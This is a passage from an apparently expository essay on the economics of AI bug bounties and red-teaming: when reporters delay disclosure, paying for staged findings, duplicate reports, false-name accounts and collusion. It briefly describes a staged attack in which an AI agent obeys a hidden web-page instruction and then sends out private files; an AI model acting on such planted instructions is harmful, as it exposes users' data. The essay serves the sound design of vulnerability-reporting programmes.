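Take a finding that no further work would improve. Write *B*(*t*) for the bounty in week *t*, and δ for the value today of a dollar received a week from now. A reporter who means to sell to the developer at some point has no reason to wait if, in every week,

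*B*(*t*) ≥ δ · *B*(*t* + 1)

The bounty must never grow faster than the reporter's discount rate. Checking this one week at a time is enough, because a reporter who never gains by waiting one more week can't gain by waiting several.

The examples below use δ = 0.98, which allows the bounty to grow by about 2% a week. A reporter with this δ is fairly impatient and values $1,000 a year from now at about $350. Someone with δ = 0.999 would delay reporting if the bounty grew by more than 0.1% a week. Because the developer doesn't know how patient reporters are, the bounty is safe only if it never rises.

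Fear of being overtaken also discourages waiting. If a reporter thinks there is a chance *h* each week that someone else will report the finding first, the condition loosens to *B*(*t*) ≥ δ(1 − *h*) · *B*(*t* + 1). Schechter's rising reward relies on this fear. In the version that starts at $100 and rises by a dollar a day, a reporter who sees a 1% daily risk of losing the finding would report it at once. If the same reporter were certain that nobody else had it, they would do best to wait about 246 days and collect about $346. A dominant strategy must be best whatever rivals do, including when they submit nothing, so prompt reporting is dominant only if it is best when *h* is zero.

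A contest acts like a sudden jump in the bounty. If a reporter finds a data leak nine weeks before a contest and is sure to win with it, a $5,000 bounty prevents waiting only if the contest prize is less than about $6,000. If the prize is $15,000, the bounty would have to be about $12,500.

An expected increase in the bounty has the same effect. Anyone who had known a few weeks ahead that Google would raise some rewards by 200% could have gained by holding a finding back. A developer can remove this temptation by promising to pay earlier reporters the difference, as OpenAI did after one increase. If the bounty rises from *B* to *B*′ after *T* weeks, a reporter who didn't wait receives *B* now and the rest later, which is worth

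*B* + δᵀ(*B*′ − *B*) ≥ δᵀ*B*′

The right-hand side is the payoff from waiting. The promise has to cover reports made long before a bounty increase, because with a weekly discount factor of δ = 0.98, a reporter would wait up to 54 weeks for a bounty to triple.

The developer could also lower the bounty as a model ages. This strengthens the incentive to report promptly, but the developer can't observe when a vulnerability was discovered, so it also pays less to people who discovered one late and reported it the same day. Those whose reserve prices exceed the reduced bounty will sell elsewhere.

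### Testers who are paid while they search

A reporter may also earn something by holding a finding. If keeping it for another week is worth *u*, the condition becomes

*B*(*t*) ≥ *u* + δ · *B*(*t* + 1)

*Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2025) studies this condition for a single agent who privately learns when a breakthrough happens and can prove it at any later time. The principal can use the breakthrough only after the agent discloses it. The paper assumes a conflict of interest, meaning the agent would be worse off than before if the principal used the breakthrough purely for its own benefit. In one example, a manager conceals that a team member has acquired a new skill because headquarters would move that person elsewhere.

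Under an ordinary bounty, the reporter loses no income by disclosing, since the developer pays nothing before disclosure. A contract tester on a weekly retainer can face a conflict. Suppose a developer pays $2,000 a week until the tester reports a way past a new safeguard. If the contract has no end date, a tester who succeeds in the first week and reports it gives up future payments with a present value of $100,000. The developer would have to pay that much on top of the ordinary bounty to make disclosure worthwhile.

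A deadline reduces the extra payment needed for disclosure. If the retainer stops after ten weeks whatever happens, that payment is only $18,293 at the start, $7,763 with four weeks left, and zero after the deadline.

Curello and Sinander explain why a deadline is better than a smaller retainer that never ends. If the tester never finds anything, paying $366 a week forever costs the developer about the same as the ten-week contract. But the remaining retainer is then always worth the same to the tester, so the extra payment for disclosure stays at about $18,300. Moving the money to the early weeks makes the remaining retainer shrink over time, which lowers the payment for every later disclosure.

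They prove that simple deadlines are the only schemes worth using when, before the breakthrough, the principal's payoff changes linearly with the agent's, up to the level the principal likes best. Otherwise, a gradual decline may be better. In all the schemes worth using, the agent is exactly indifferent between disclosing now, later and never. The agent has no rivals in the model, so the incentives for prompt disclosure don't depend on fear of being overtaken.

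A developer that wants the tester to keep working can avoid the problem more simply by letting the retainer continue after disclosure.

### Claiming to have found a flaw later

Timing causes more trouble when reporters name prices and compete. Suppose each finding is worth $12,000 to a developer that has enough repair staff for only one a month. Each month it buys the cheapest finding on offer and pays the next-lowest price, or $12,000 if there is no other offer. Three reporters have findings:

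| Reporter | Month of discovery | Reserve price |
|---|---|---|
| A | March | $2,000 |
| B | March | $4,000 |
| C | April | $6,000 |

If everyone reports honestly and immediately, A sells in March for $4,000 and B sells in April for $6,000. But if A waits until April to report, B sells in March without competition, and A competes only with C in April and receives $6,000. This example adapts one about ice-cream buyers in Parkes's *Online Mechanisms* (2007). Honesty would be dominant in each month's auction if it were the only one, but a reporter who can choose between auctions can also choose whom to compete against.

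A threshold payment that covers both months fixes this. A could have asked for just under $6,000 and still sold in April, so A should receive $6,000 even though A sells in March. B also receives $6,000, so the developer pays $12,000 in total instead of $10,000. The developer doesn't know A's threshold until April, but it can pay A $4,000 in March and the other $2,000 in April.

Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005), in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods*, give the general condition for bidders who state a value, an arrival time and a departure time. They assume bidders can claim to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. Payments that make honesty dominant exist if and only if a bidder with a higher value, an earlier arrival and a later departure never has a lower chance of winning. The price a bidder faces can't depend on that bidder's own stated value, and claiming a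 later arrival must never lower that price.

Reporters fit this assumption well, since nobody can submit a working exploit before discovering it. For them, the condition means reporting a finding later must never raise the threshold payment. This matches the rule that a bounty should never rise, because bidders in this model don't discount the future.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also show that accepting the best available offer in each period secures at least half of the total value possible with perfect foresight. No deterministic rule that makes honesty dominant can guarantee more. But their result requires that bidders can't pretend to be available for longer than they are. A developer could enforce this by making the April payment only if the finding is still unpublished.

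A developer that uses early reports to learn what findings cost can also cause reporters to delay. Suppose it wants one finding. It notes the first two asking prices without buying, then offers the lower one to each later reporter until someone accepts. The first two reporters ask $4,000 and $8,000. A third, who wants $6,000, refuses the $4,000 offer, and a fourth accepts it. The first reporter gets nothing. If this reporter had waited until just after the third, the first two prices would have been $8,000 and $6,000, and the reporter could have sold for $6,000.

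Parkes corrects the auction version of this rule with one change. After the first two offers, the developer buys from the cheaper reporter at the other's price if the cheaper reporter is still available, and otherwise continues as before. The first reporter now sells for $8,000 and has no reason to wait. With this change, reporting both price and arrival honestly is a dominant strategy.

### When rivals can build on a first result

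Many attacks are built in steps. A tester might get an AI agent to follow a hidden instruction on a web page, then look for a way to make the agent send out private files. The first step is a stage finding, a partial finding that someone could develop into a more severe one. The four Edge flaws that together earned $175,000 at Pwn2Own were stage findings until one researcher combined them.

*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) models a similar problem in scientific research as a treasure hunt. A project is a network of tasks, some of which become available only to people who know the solutions to earlier ones. The time each person needs for a task follows an exponential distribution, so their chance of solving it in the next hour doesn't depend on how long they have already worked. The first person to share a solution publicly receives that task's reward, and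 everyone else can then start on any tasks the solution makes available.

Their simplest example has two equally able people and two tasks with rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂. The second task takes twice as long on average as the first. If both people share the first solution as soon as they have it, each expects half of the total reward, (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/2.

Now suppose one of them withholds the first solution until the second task is done, while the rival still shares at once. There are three possible outcomes:

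| Outcome | Probability | Withholder's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The withholder finishes both tasks before the rival finishes the first | 1/6 | *R*₁ + *R*₂ |
| The withholder solves the first task first, but the rival solves and shares it before the withholder finishes the second | 1/3 | *R*₂/2 |
| The rival solves the first task first | 1/2 | *R*₂/2 |

The withholder's average is (2*R*₁ + 7*R*₂)/12, which is more than half the total if *R*₂ is more than four times *R*₁. With a first reward of $2,000 and a second of $10,000, withholding brings $6,167 on average and sharing brings $6,000. If the first reward is raised to $3,000, sharing brings more on average, at $6,500 compared with $6,333 for withholding.

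The total reward is fixed, so one person loses whatever the other gains by withholding. The plan that is better against a rival who shares is therefore also better against a rival who withholds. Sharing at once is dominant if 4*R*₁ is greater than *R*₂, and withholding is dominant if 4*R*₁ is less than *R*₂. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this example allows only two plans, while a real researcher could wait for any length of time.

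For longer delays and more people, they compare what secrecy risks with what it gains. Let *b*₁ be the combined rate at which rivals solve the first task, *b*₂ their combined rate on the second, and *a*₂ the withholder's own rate on the second. Sharing at once is best if

*b*₁ · *R*₁ ≥ *a*₂ · *R*₂ · *b*₂/(*a*₂ + *b*₂)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the withholder can expect to lose the first reward to a rival. The right-hand side is the rate at which the withholder finishes the second task, multiplied by what the head start adds to the second reward. The fraction appears because the withholder would sometimes have won the second task even in an open race.

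If some people are better than others by the same factor at every task, rewards in proportion to difficulty always satisfy this condition. For example, if the first task takes a typical person two weeks and the second takes six, rewards of $5,000 and $15,000 are enough. For tasks in a single line, the first reward needs to be only α times its proportional amount, where α is the strongest person's share of everyone's combined ability. Rough estimates of difficulty are therefore good enough. If α is one half, each estimate can be off by a third in either direction.

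Under proportional rewards, sharing at once is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Each person shares at once because others are working on the same task and will share their own solutions at once. If rivals can't solve the first task but could easily finish the second, *b*₁ is zero, and no reward for the first task, however large, makes sharing at once the best choice, because the withholder can collect that reward later without risking its loss. A red-teamer with an unusual way into a system may be in this position.

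*Award Structure in Collaborative Contests* (Siderius and Mostagir, 2019), a preliminary study of a similar two-stage contest, finds that the same rewards can support several equilibria. In one kind, people publish first-stage results only at certain intervals. If everyone expects nobody to publish before Thursday, someone with a result on Monday has little fear of being overtaken and also waits. Long intervals also sustain themselves because most rivals have solved the first stage by the end of one, so publishing then helps few of them catch up. A developer that relied on such an equilibrium could get prompt reports from one group of testers and slow ones from another under identical rules.

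In networks with branches, Banerjee and colleagues find that people tend to crowd onto the same task unless rewards are exactly proportional to difficulty. Crowding doesn't slow down a project when everyone has the same relative strengths, but it can when they are specialists. A developer usually hires outside red-teamers because they are good at different things.

The developer must also decide whether to tell other testers that someone has reported a first stage. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study contests in which nobody knows whether success is possible. If the organiser announces successes as they happen, contestants become discouraged when a long time passes without one. Keeping successes secret and splitting the prize equally among all who succeed can produce more effort than announcing the first success and giving that contestant the whole prize.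 The organiser in their main model sees every success immediately, so contestants can't hoard them. For a developer, secrecy also avoids publishing half of a working attack.

### When the repair ends the work

A reporter normally sends an intermediate finding to the developer privately, so rivals can't build on it. But the developer may repair the flaw, and then the reporter can't build on it either. A red-teamer who reports early can therefore lose any chance of completing the second stage, whereas a researcher in the treasure hunt who shares a finding loses a head start.

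Let *R*₁ be the bounty for the finding as it stands and *R*₂ the bounty for the more severe version. Another week of work costs the reporter *k* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the reporter can still submit the first stage a week late. Reporting now is therefore at least as good as trying for one more week if

*R*₁ ≥ δ[*q* · *R*₂ + (1 − *q*)*R*₁] − *k*

Solving for the first bounty gives

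*R*₁ ≥ (δ*qR*₂ − *k*)/(1 − δ(1 − *q*))

Suppose the severe version pays $25,000, a week's work costs $1,000, and the weekly chance of success is 20%. The numerator is $4,900 − $1,000 = $3,900 and the denominator is 0.216, so the first-stage bounty must be about $18,056. The project is worth the same amount to someone who keeps working until it succeeds, so this bounty removes any gain from waiting, however long.

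The required amount is 72% of the full bounty, although any given week is likely to end in failure. A failed week costs the reporter only $1,000 and a short delay in collecting the first bounty, so trying again is cheap. The cost of the work therefore matters a great deal, especially when success is unlikely:

| Weekly chance of success | Work costs nothing | Work costs $1,000 a week | Work costs $3,000 a week |
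|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $17,754 | $3,261 | $0 |
| 20% | $22,685 | $18,056 | $8,796 |
| 50% | $24,020 | $22,059 | $18,137 |

A reporter who can leave an AI agent working on the problem overnight is close to the case in the first column. Cheaper tools therefore mean that a program must pay more to get early reports, even if the tools don't improve anyone's chance of success.

The risk of losing the finding reduces the required bounty, as it did for finished findings. If the reporter sees a 10% chance each week that a rival's report or a routine update will make the finding worthless, $11,583 is enough. But a developer that wants prompt reporting to be dominant can't rely on the reporter seeing that risk, and it doesn't know *q* or *k*. To persuade even a reporter who is nearly certain to succeed next week at no cost, it would have to pay 98% of the full bounty, or $24,500, for the first stage.

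Published reward tables have much larger gaps than this. GitHub's invitation-only programme pays $7,500 for a medium finding and $30,000 for a critical one. Assume that a repair would end the reporter's work on the medium finding and that another week of work costs $1,000. The reporter then does better by waiting if the chance of turning it into a critical finding is more than about 5% a week.

A high bounty for first stages can still be good value. If every reporter had the prospects in the main example, the developer would pay $18,056 at once instead of $25,000 about five weeks later, and would fix the vulnerability sooner. But it would have to pay $18,056 for every similar finding, including those that nobody could develop further.

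Lowering the bounty for the severe version would also reduce the temptation to wait. With a first bounty of $5,000 and the same prospects, the second could be at most about $10,600. But the developer would then lose severe findings to any buyer who offered more.

### Paying for later stages without losing the first

A developer can avoid this choice by paying *R*₁ on the first report and adding *R*₂ − *R*₁ if the finding later proves severe. Suppose the severity emerges after *T* weeks, the same time the reporter would have needed. A prompt report then brings

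*R*₁ + δᵀ(*R*₂ − *R*₁)

while waiting brings δᵀ*R*₂. The prompt report is better by (1 − δᵀ)*R*₁, which is never negative. This is the same calculation as for back-payment after an increase in the bounty, and it holds whatever *q*, *k* and the rivals' plans happen to be. The developer doesn't have to estimate anyone's prospects.

Three versions of this idea differ in who establishes the severity.

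**The developer investigates.** The reporter submits the first stage, and the developer's own staff find out how far an attacker could have taken it. This spares the reporter the work, but the calculation holds only if the staff are at least as likely to succeed, and as quickly, as the reporter would have been. If they had an even chance of finding the severe version after five weeks, a $5,000 first bounty and a $20,000 top-up would be worth about $14,000 to the reporter. Continuing alone is worth $18,056, so the reporter would delay reporting. The staff also have a reason not to look very hard, because the company saves $20,000 if they miss the severe version. The promise of a top-up is therefore much more believable if an outside assessor investigates.

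**The reporter continues on an unpatched copy.** The developer repairs the public system at once but keeps an isolated copy of the old version and lets the reporter keep working on it. The reporter therefore doesn't have to trust the developer's staff to search. With the same $5,000 and $20,000, reporting promptly and continuing is worth $18,519 to the reporter, $463 more than keeping the finding secret.

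This protects users quickly, but it means paying for a severe attack that the developer has already prevented. Excluding the cost of the copy, it costs less than paying everyone $18,056 if fewer than about 65% of first-stage findings turn out to be severe. Keeping an old set of model weights is fairly easy, but copying an agent product is harder because the copy needs the same tools and realistic fake customer data.

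The developer will probably want to set a time limit on the right to continue. In this example, a ten-week right would be worth $17,332, including the first bounty. That isn't quite enough to prevent waiting, but fourteen weeks would be. Reporters with slower projects would need longer, so any limit removes the guarantee for some of them.

**The developer pays by root cause.** The bounty depends on the worst outcome the underlying flaw would allow, even if the reporter has demonstrated less. A reporter who shows that an agent obeys instructions on web pages would receive the full $25,000 at once if the same flaw lets an attacker extract private files. Reporters gain nothing by waiting, and the developer doesn't need a copy or a second payment.

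Root-cause payment works only when a single flaw causes the severe outcome, so it doesn't help with a chain of separate flaws like the one in Edge. The developer also has to judge the worst case without a demonstration, so a reporter who expects a cautious judgement will still want to build the full attack first as proof.

For such chains, the strongest of these remedies is to give the reporter an unpatched copy, because the developer can then repair each link while the reporter looks for the next. The developer also needs a clear rule for who may continue when two people report the same link.

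### Reporting what is learned month by month

A single report can't capture information that arrives over time. At the first stage, even an honest reporter can only roughly estimate how likely the finding is to develop further. If the developer waits to ask until the outcome is known, the flaw stays open in the meantime, and the reporter can tailor the report to what happened. The developer can instead ask at each stage what the reporter has just learned.

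Suppose a developer offers two contracts to anyone who reports a first stage and continues on an unpatched copy. One pays $6,000 with nothing to follow. The other pays $3,000, plus $15,000 if the severe version works. Ignoring delay and the cost of the work, these are the average payments to reporters with poor and good prospects:

| Chance of success | $6,000 contract | $3,000 contract with top-up | Choice after the outcome is known |
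|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $4,500 | $7,200 |
| 60% | $6,000 | $12,000 | $13,200 |

Reporters who must choose a contract at the start pick the one that fits their finding's prospects, so the developer learns which findings deserve urgent attention. If reporters could choose after learning the outcome, everyone would take the $6,000 after a failure and the $18,000 after a success, and the developer would pay both kinds of reporter $1,200 more.

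*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) makes the general point that people have fewer ways to lie when they report each piece of private information before learning the next than when they learn everything first. A designer can therefore achieve more outcomes with a series of reports than with one report at the end.

They also extend Myerson's monotonicity condition to such series. The main complication is that a price named today can affect purchases in later periods as well. Consider a red-teamer who produces one finding a month. Let *x*₁(*p*) and *x*₂(*p*) be the chances that the developer buys this month's finding and next month's, when the red-teamer names the price *p* now. Next month's reserve price is uncertain, but on average it is φ dollars higher for each extra dollar of this month's. Comparing an honest report with a false one in both directions, as in the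 proof of Myerson's theorem, shows that

*x*₁(*p*) + δφ · *x*₂(*p*)

must not rise with *p*. Here δ is a monthly discount factor, about 0.92 at the earlier weekly rate. Pavan and colleagues call φ an impulse response, since it measures how strongly a change in today's information carries over into the future.

For example, a developer might compensate reporters who miss a sale by giving them priority next month. Suppose naming $8,000 instead of $3,000 lowers the chance of a sale this month from 80% to 60% but raises next month's chance from 50% to 80%. If φ is 0.5, the change this month subtracts 0.20 from the total and the change next month adds 0.92 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.138. The total falls, so suitable payments can keep reporters honest. If φ is 0.9, next month adds 0.248, so the total rises and no payments could make honesty best for reporters at both prices.

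The full condition, which Pavan and colleagues call integral monotonicity, averages these weighted effects over the possible futures and adds them up across all the types between the true one and the false one. It is necessary and sufficient when the chances of what happens next depend only on a person's current type and past decisions. A simpler test is often enough. If a reporter's costs tend to persist and past purchases don't affect them, it suffices that naming a higher price in any period never increases purchases in that period or later.

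When it is largely a matter of luck whether a stage finding develops, φ is close to zero. The developer then has to set little more than the first payment at the first report, and can wait for a later report to set the price of the severe version.

Revenue equivalence also holds here. With a single reporter, the buying rule determines the total present value of the payments for each course of events, up to one constant, but not their timing. A developer can therefore pay more at the start and less later, or the reverse, as long as the total present value stays the same and the reporter can't quit between payments.

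These results concern equilibrium, not dominance, and they require each person to have correct beliefs about how their own information will develop. Someone who has just found an odd behaviour in a new model and has no idea where it leads is unlikely to have such beliefs. The top-up on an unpatched copy requires less of the reporter, because reporting promptly leaves them better off whether the finding develops next week, next year or never.

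## Duplicate findings, split reports and agreements between reporters

A finding can lose its resale value even if the reporter never shows it to the developer. If a second reporter discloses the same finding, the developer can repair the flaw, and the first reporter's copy stops working.

### When a reserve price depends on a rival

In the earlier prompt-injection example, $3,800 of the reporter's $4,000 reserve price came from the chance to develop the flaw further. If a rival reports the same flaw and the developer repairs it, there is nothing left to develop, and the reserve price falls to $200, which is the $500 cost of writing the report minus $300 for the credit. A reporter who thinks this is 50% likely would accept $2,100. The right price to name therefore depends on what the rival does.

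A reporter's reserve price can depend on what a rival knows, even when their findings differ. Suppose reporters A and B hold different jailbreaks of the same general kind, and each has a private estimate of what such a jailbreak is worth elsewhere. Each estimate contains information the other reporter lacks, so a reporter's true reserve price might be their own estimate plus half of the other's. Economists call such values interdependent and the private estimates signals.

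Honesty generally can't be a dominant strategy here, as Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing*. The developer needs everyone's signals to work out each reporter's price, so one false signal distorts the payments to honest reporters. An ex post equilibrium is still possible, in which honesty is best for each reporter whatever signals the others have, as long as the others report them honestly.

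Suppose A's estimate is $2,000 and B's is $4,000, so their reserve prices are $4,000 and $5,000. The developer asks both reporters for their estimates and buys from the one with the lower estimate. A could have stated anything up to $4,000 and still sold. With an estimate of $4,000, A's reserve price would have been $6,000, so the developer pays A $6,000. B could win by stating $1,000, but the same calculation would give B only $3,000, which is $2,000 below B's reserve price.

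Suppose B falsely states $2,200. If A is honest, A sells for $3,300, even though A's reserve price is still $4,000. A would have done better to state $3,000 and lose the sale.

Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, carry Myerson's theorem over to this setting for a single-object auction. In the version for buying, let *s* be a reporter's signal and *r*(*s*) the reserve price it implies, given everyone else's signals. If *r* rises steadily with *s*, an ex post equilibrium requires that a higher signal never improve the reporter's chance of selling, and that the payment be

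*t*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) · *x*(*s*) + ∫ₛᴴ *r*′(*z*) · *x*(*z*) d*z* + *k*

Here *r*′ is the rate at which the reserve price rises with the signal. When reserve prices are private, *r*(*s*) is *s* and *r*′ is 1, so the formula reduces to Myerson's.

Buying from the cheapest reporter isn't always monotone in this sense. Suppose A and B hold similar jailbreaks that the same update will block, and only A knows when the update is due. A won't deal with brokers and has a reserve price of $2,000 plus $100 for each week the jailbreak will keep working. B can sell to a broker for $1,000 for each of those weeks. B is cheaper if one week remains, at $1,000 to A's $2,100, but A is cheaper if five weeks remain, at $2,500 to B's $5,000. The developer would buy from A at the higher of A's two reserve prices but not at the lower, so no payments can make A honest about the date.

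The usual assumption that rules this out is single-crossing, under which a person's signal affects their own value at least as much as it affects anyone else's. Eden, Feldman and colleagues show that without this assumption, an auctioneer selling one item can't in general guarantee a better result than giving it to a random bidder.

These rules also require the developer to know how each signal affects each reserve price, which is unlikely in a market for jailbreaks, and they allow each reporter only one private number. Goyal and Narayanan cite a proof by Jehiel and others that when people have several private numbers and interdependent values, the only deterministic rules that keep them honest in this way are generally those whose outcomes don't depend on what they report. A posted bounty requires much less information, but each reporter still has to guess how long the finding will keep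 its value.

### Paying only the first reporter

Bounty programs usually pay only for the first report of a vulnerability, so submitting it from five accounts earns no more than submitting it from one.

The rule also handles the loss of resale value fairly well. Suppose the same reporter has a reserve price of $4,000 and the bounty is $5,000. If nobody else has reported the flaw, the reporter gains $1,000 by disclosing it. If someone has, the reporter wastes $500 on writing the report but gives up no resale value, because the developer would have repaired the flaw anyway. Reporting is worthwhile unless the chance of being second is above two-thirds.

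The drawback of paying only the first reporter is that it creates a race. A reporter who fears being second will send a thin report today instead of a thorough one next week, and a rival who did the same work gets nothing, which also affects how much people search. But a race also encourages the prompt reporting that developers want. HackerOne reduces the rival's loss slightly by giving two reputation points, instead of the usual seven, for a duplicate that arrives before the developer has resolved the flaw.

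### Equal shares and extra accounts

Dividing the bounty equally among everyone who reports the flaw seems fairer, but it rewards people for reporting from several accounts. If two people find a flaw with a $10,000 bounty and each reports it once, each gets $5,000. If one of them opens three extra accounts and reports it from all four, that person gets four of the five shares, or $8,000, and the other gets $2,000. If both open three extra accounts, each gets $5,000 again, but the developer has eight reports to read instead of two.

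Platforms that run contests for finding flaws in blockchain programs have tried to fix this by shrinking the total as duplicates arrive. Code4rena's *Awarding* page gives the formula for a high-severity finding that *n* people report. Each of them receives

10 · 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / *n* points

Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* page describes a milder reduction. A sole finder gets 10 points, two finders get 4.5 each and three get 2.7 each, so each additional finder multiplies the combined total by 0.9. The points determine shares of a prize pot, so their value in money depends on the rest of the contest.

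If each point is worth $1,000 and one other person has reported the same flaw, a reporter with several accounts would collect:

| Accounts used | Equal split | Factor of 0.9 | Factor of 0.85 | Factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,250 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $6,667 | $5,400 | $4,817 | $1,667 |
| 3 | $7,500 | $5,468 | $4,606 | $938 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $5,249 | $4,176 | $500 |

So a second account can still be profitable under both platforms' formulas. *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, by the pseudonymous auditor Drastic Watermelon (2025), shows this and also notes that a sole finder loses points by duplicating a report. At Code4rena's factor, a second account gains $567 if one other person has the finding and loses $1,500 if nobody does, so it is worth opening only if the chance that someone else has the finding is above about 73%. At a factor of 0.9, that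 threshold drops to 53%.

Some contests remove even this risk by judging submissions while the contest is still open. A contestant can then submit once, learn that two others have the same finding, and submit it again from two more accounts. In Drastic Watermelon's example, this raises the contestant's combined score from 2.7 points to 3.9.

How strong would the reduction have to be? Let *d* be the factor and *m* the number of other people who have reported the flaw. Opening a second account multiplies a reporter's total by

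2*d*(*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2)

With one other reporter, using a second account brings no gain if *d* is 0.75 or less. As the number of other reporters grows, this limit falls towards 0.5, so only a factor of 0.5 or less makes one account best in every case. That is harsh on honest reporters. At a factor of 0.5, two people who reported the same $10,000 finding would get $2,500 each, so anyone with a reserve price of $3,000 who expected a duplicate would have reason to look for another buyer.

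Any factor below 1 also rewards people for teaming up. Under Code4rena's formula, two holders of the same finding who submit separately share $8,500, while a team that submits once gets $10,000. Code4rena intends this, and its *Judging criteria* page lists encouraging teams among its goals, alongside rewarding unique findings and resisting extra accounts.

### Buying from the cheaper holder

The developer could instead ask both holders for prices and buy from the one who asks less, at the other's price, up to a ceiling of $10,000. If their reserve prices are $3,000 and $5,000 and both report them honestly, the first sells for $5,000.

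Whether honest reporting is dominant depends on where the reporters' reserve prices come from. Suppose two reporters each used a different private technique that also works against other companies' models, and reporting the finding would reveal the technique. The reporter who loses the sale keeps the technique and its value. The sale is then an ordinary second-price auction with the threshold payments described earlier, and neither reporter acting alone can gain by naming a false price.

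If a finding's resale value instead disappears once the developer repairs the flaw, the second reporter would rather sell at $3,000 than see a $5,000 finding become worthless, and so would undercut the first. Each reporter does best to ask only for the cost of writing the report, perhaps $500, so the developer pays $500 for a finding that was worth thousands to both. But reporters who expect this have good reason to sell to a broker first.

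Even with private techniques, where honesty is dominant for each reporter, the two could agree that the second will stay silent. Without a rival, the first receives the $10,000 ceiling, so their joint payment rises from $5,000 to $10,000. The second would have gained nothing by participating honestly and should accept almost any bribe, and the first can afford to pay up to $5,000.

The developer would also need a neutral assessor or secure hardware, as described earlier, to confirm that the two findings are the same before buying from either reporter.

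### One attack under several names

A reporter can also use extra accounts to split a single finding into parts. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a rule false-name-proof if being honest and using only one name is a dominant strategy.

The first example is an auction of two items. One bidder values each item at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. The standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism charges each winner the loss their presence causes everyone else. Under one name, the first bidder wins both items and pays 12. If the same bidder uses two names and bids 7 for one item under each, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, so the total falls to 10.

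Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction can always give the items to the people who value them most. The impossibility arises when items can be worth more together than apart. In the standard auction, bidders gain nothing by using false names when the units are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

The steps of a multi-step attack are worth more together than apart. Suppose a developer wants one complete attack on an AI agent, and one reporter has a reserve price of $4,000 while a rival with a different attack has a reserve price of $10,000. In the buying version of the standard auction, the cheaper reporter receives $10,000. But this reporter could submit the two halves of the attack under two names, at $2,000 each. The price of either half could have risen to $8,000 before the developer preferred the rival, so the developer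 pays $8,000 for each half, or $16,000 in total.

Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues (2011) design a remedy in *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team*. When the developer compares offers, it doubles a team's total price once for each member after the first. The two halves then beat the rival only if they ask for a combined $5,000 or less. If each asks for $2,000, each could have asked for up to $3,000, so the reporter receives $6,000. Even if both halves ask for nothing, they receive $5,000 each, which adds up to the same $10,000 as an honest single report. In general, dividing a finding into *k* parts cuts the threshold for each part by a factor of at least 2ᵏ⁻¹, so the *k* payments never add up to more than the payment for a single report.

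The penalty also applies to genuine teams. Two people who each hold half an attack and would together accept $6,000 now lose to someone who wants $10,000. Iwasaki and colleagues prove that overpayment can grow exponentially with the number of possible participants, and that no false-name-proof rule for this problem avoids this. Their guarantee also requires each person to hold only one component. For people who hold several, they propose a different rule that sets a maximum total price in advance and buys nothing if every team's price, including its penalty, exceeds that maximum.

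Checking people's identities may be simpler. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, doubt that most online services can demand identity documents, since users dislike giving them out. A bounty programme can ask for them more easily because it pays people and often needs their tax details anyway. But a reporter can still borrow a friend's name in return for a share of the bounty.

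### Payments that add up

A developer that can't tell how many people control a group of accounts would like a payment rule under which the number doesn't matter. Suppose *P*(*S*) is the payment for a report containing the set of findings *S*, and *T* is another set that shares no findings with *S*.

A person who holds both sets can submit them together or under two names. Splitting brings no gain if

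*P*(*S* and *T* together) ≥ *P*(*S*) + *P*(*T*)

Two people who hold one set each can submit them separately, or together under one name and share the money. Merging brings no gain if

*P*(*S* and *T* together) ≤ *P*(*S*) + *P*(*T*)

Both conditions hold only when the two sides are equal. Applying this equality one finding at a time shows that *P*(*S*) must be the sum of separate prices for the findings in *S*, so each finding earns the same amount regardless of which others are reported with it. A bounty per finding, with no cap and no volume bonus, satisfies this.

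Suppose the developer pays $5,000 per finding plus a $3,000 bonus to anyone who submits three. Three strangers with one finding each would receive $18,000 if they pooled their findings under one name, but $15,000 if they submitted separately. If the developer instead pays $5,000 for a person's first finding and $3,000 for each later one, a reporter with three findings can raise the total from $11,000 to $15,000 by submitting each from a separate account. Code4rena gives 10% of its main prize pool to the person or team with the most unique findings, which also rewards pooling.

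The argument also applies to payments that depend on other people's reports. A contest that divides a pot in proportion to verified points is neutral, because the value of a point depends on the full set of findings and not on who reported them. Another neutral rule pays each report for what it adds to earlier reports. If one jailbreak is worth $10,000 and a second, overlapping one adds $2,000, the reporter receives $12,000 whether they submit the two together or one after the other.

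Such neutrality isn't always possible. Iwasaki and colleagues cite a result by Hervé Moulin on scheduling jobs, where users can merge or divide their jobs to be served earlier. If users can pay one another, no rule that resists both merging and dividing stays within a fixed factor of the best schedule. For auctions of several items, *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) identifies a related condition, subadditivity, that describes exactly which allocation rules can resist false names.

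### Why side payments lead to posted prices

With additive payments, reporters gain nothing by rearranging findings among names, but the bribe in the two-holder example involved a price. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, ask which rules ensure that no two people can gain by lying together, even if one can compensate the other.

Only posted prices resist collusion by every pair of reporters, which means the offer to each reporter can't depend on what anyone else says. A rule that resists every pair also resists every larger group.

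It is easy to see why posted prices work. If my price doesn't affect your offer, lying can't help you and can only hurt me. The other direction rests on the fact that small lies are almost free. Suppose reporter *i* names *p* instead of a true reserve price *r*. In the version for buying, the loss to *i* is at most

(*p* − *r*)(*x*(*r*) − *x*(*p*))

In the earlier example of uncertain purchase, raising the price from $4,000 to $5,000 reduces the chance of selling from 60% to 50%, so this limit is $100. If the price instead rises in ten steps of $100, each step lowers the chance by one percentage point and has a limit of $1, for a total of $10. With a hundred steps, the total is $1.

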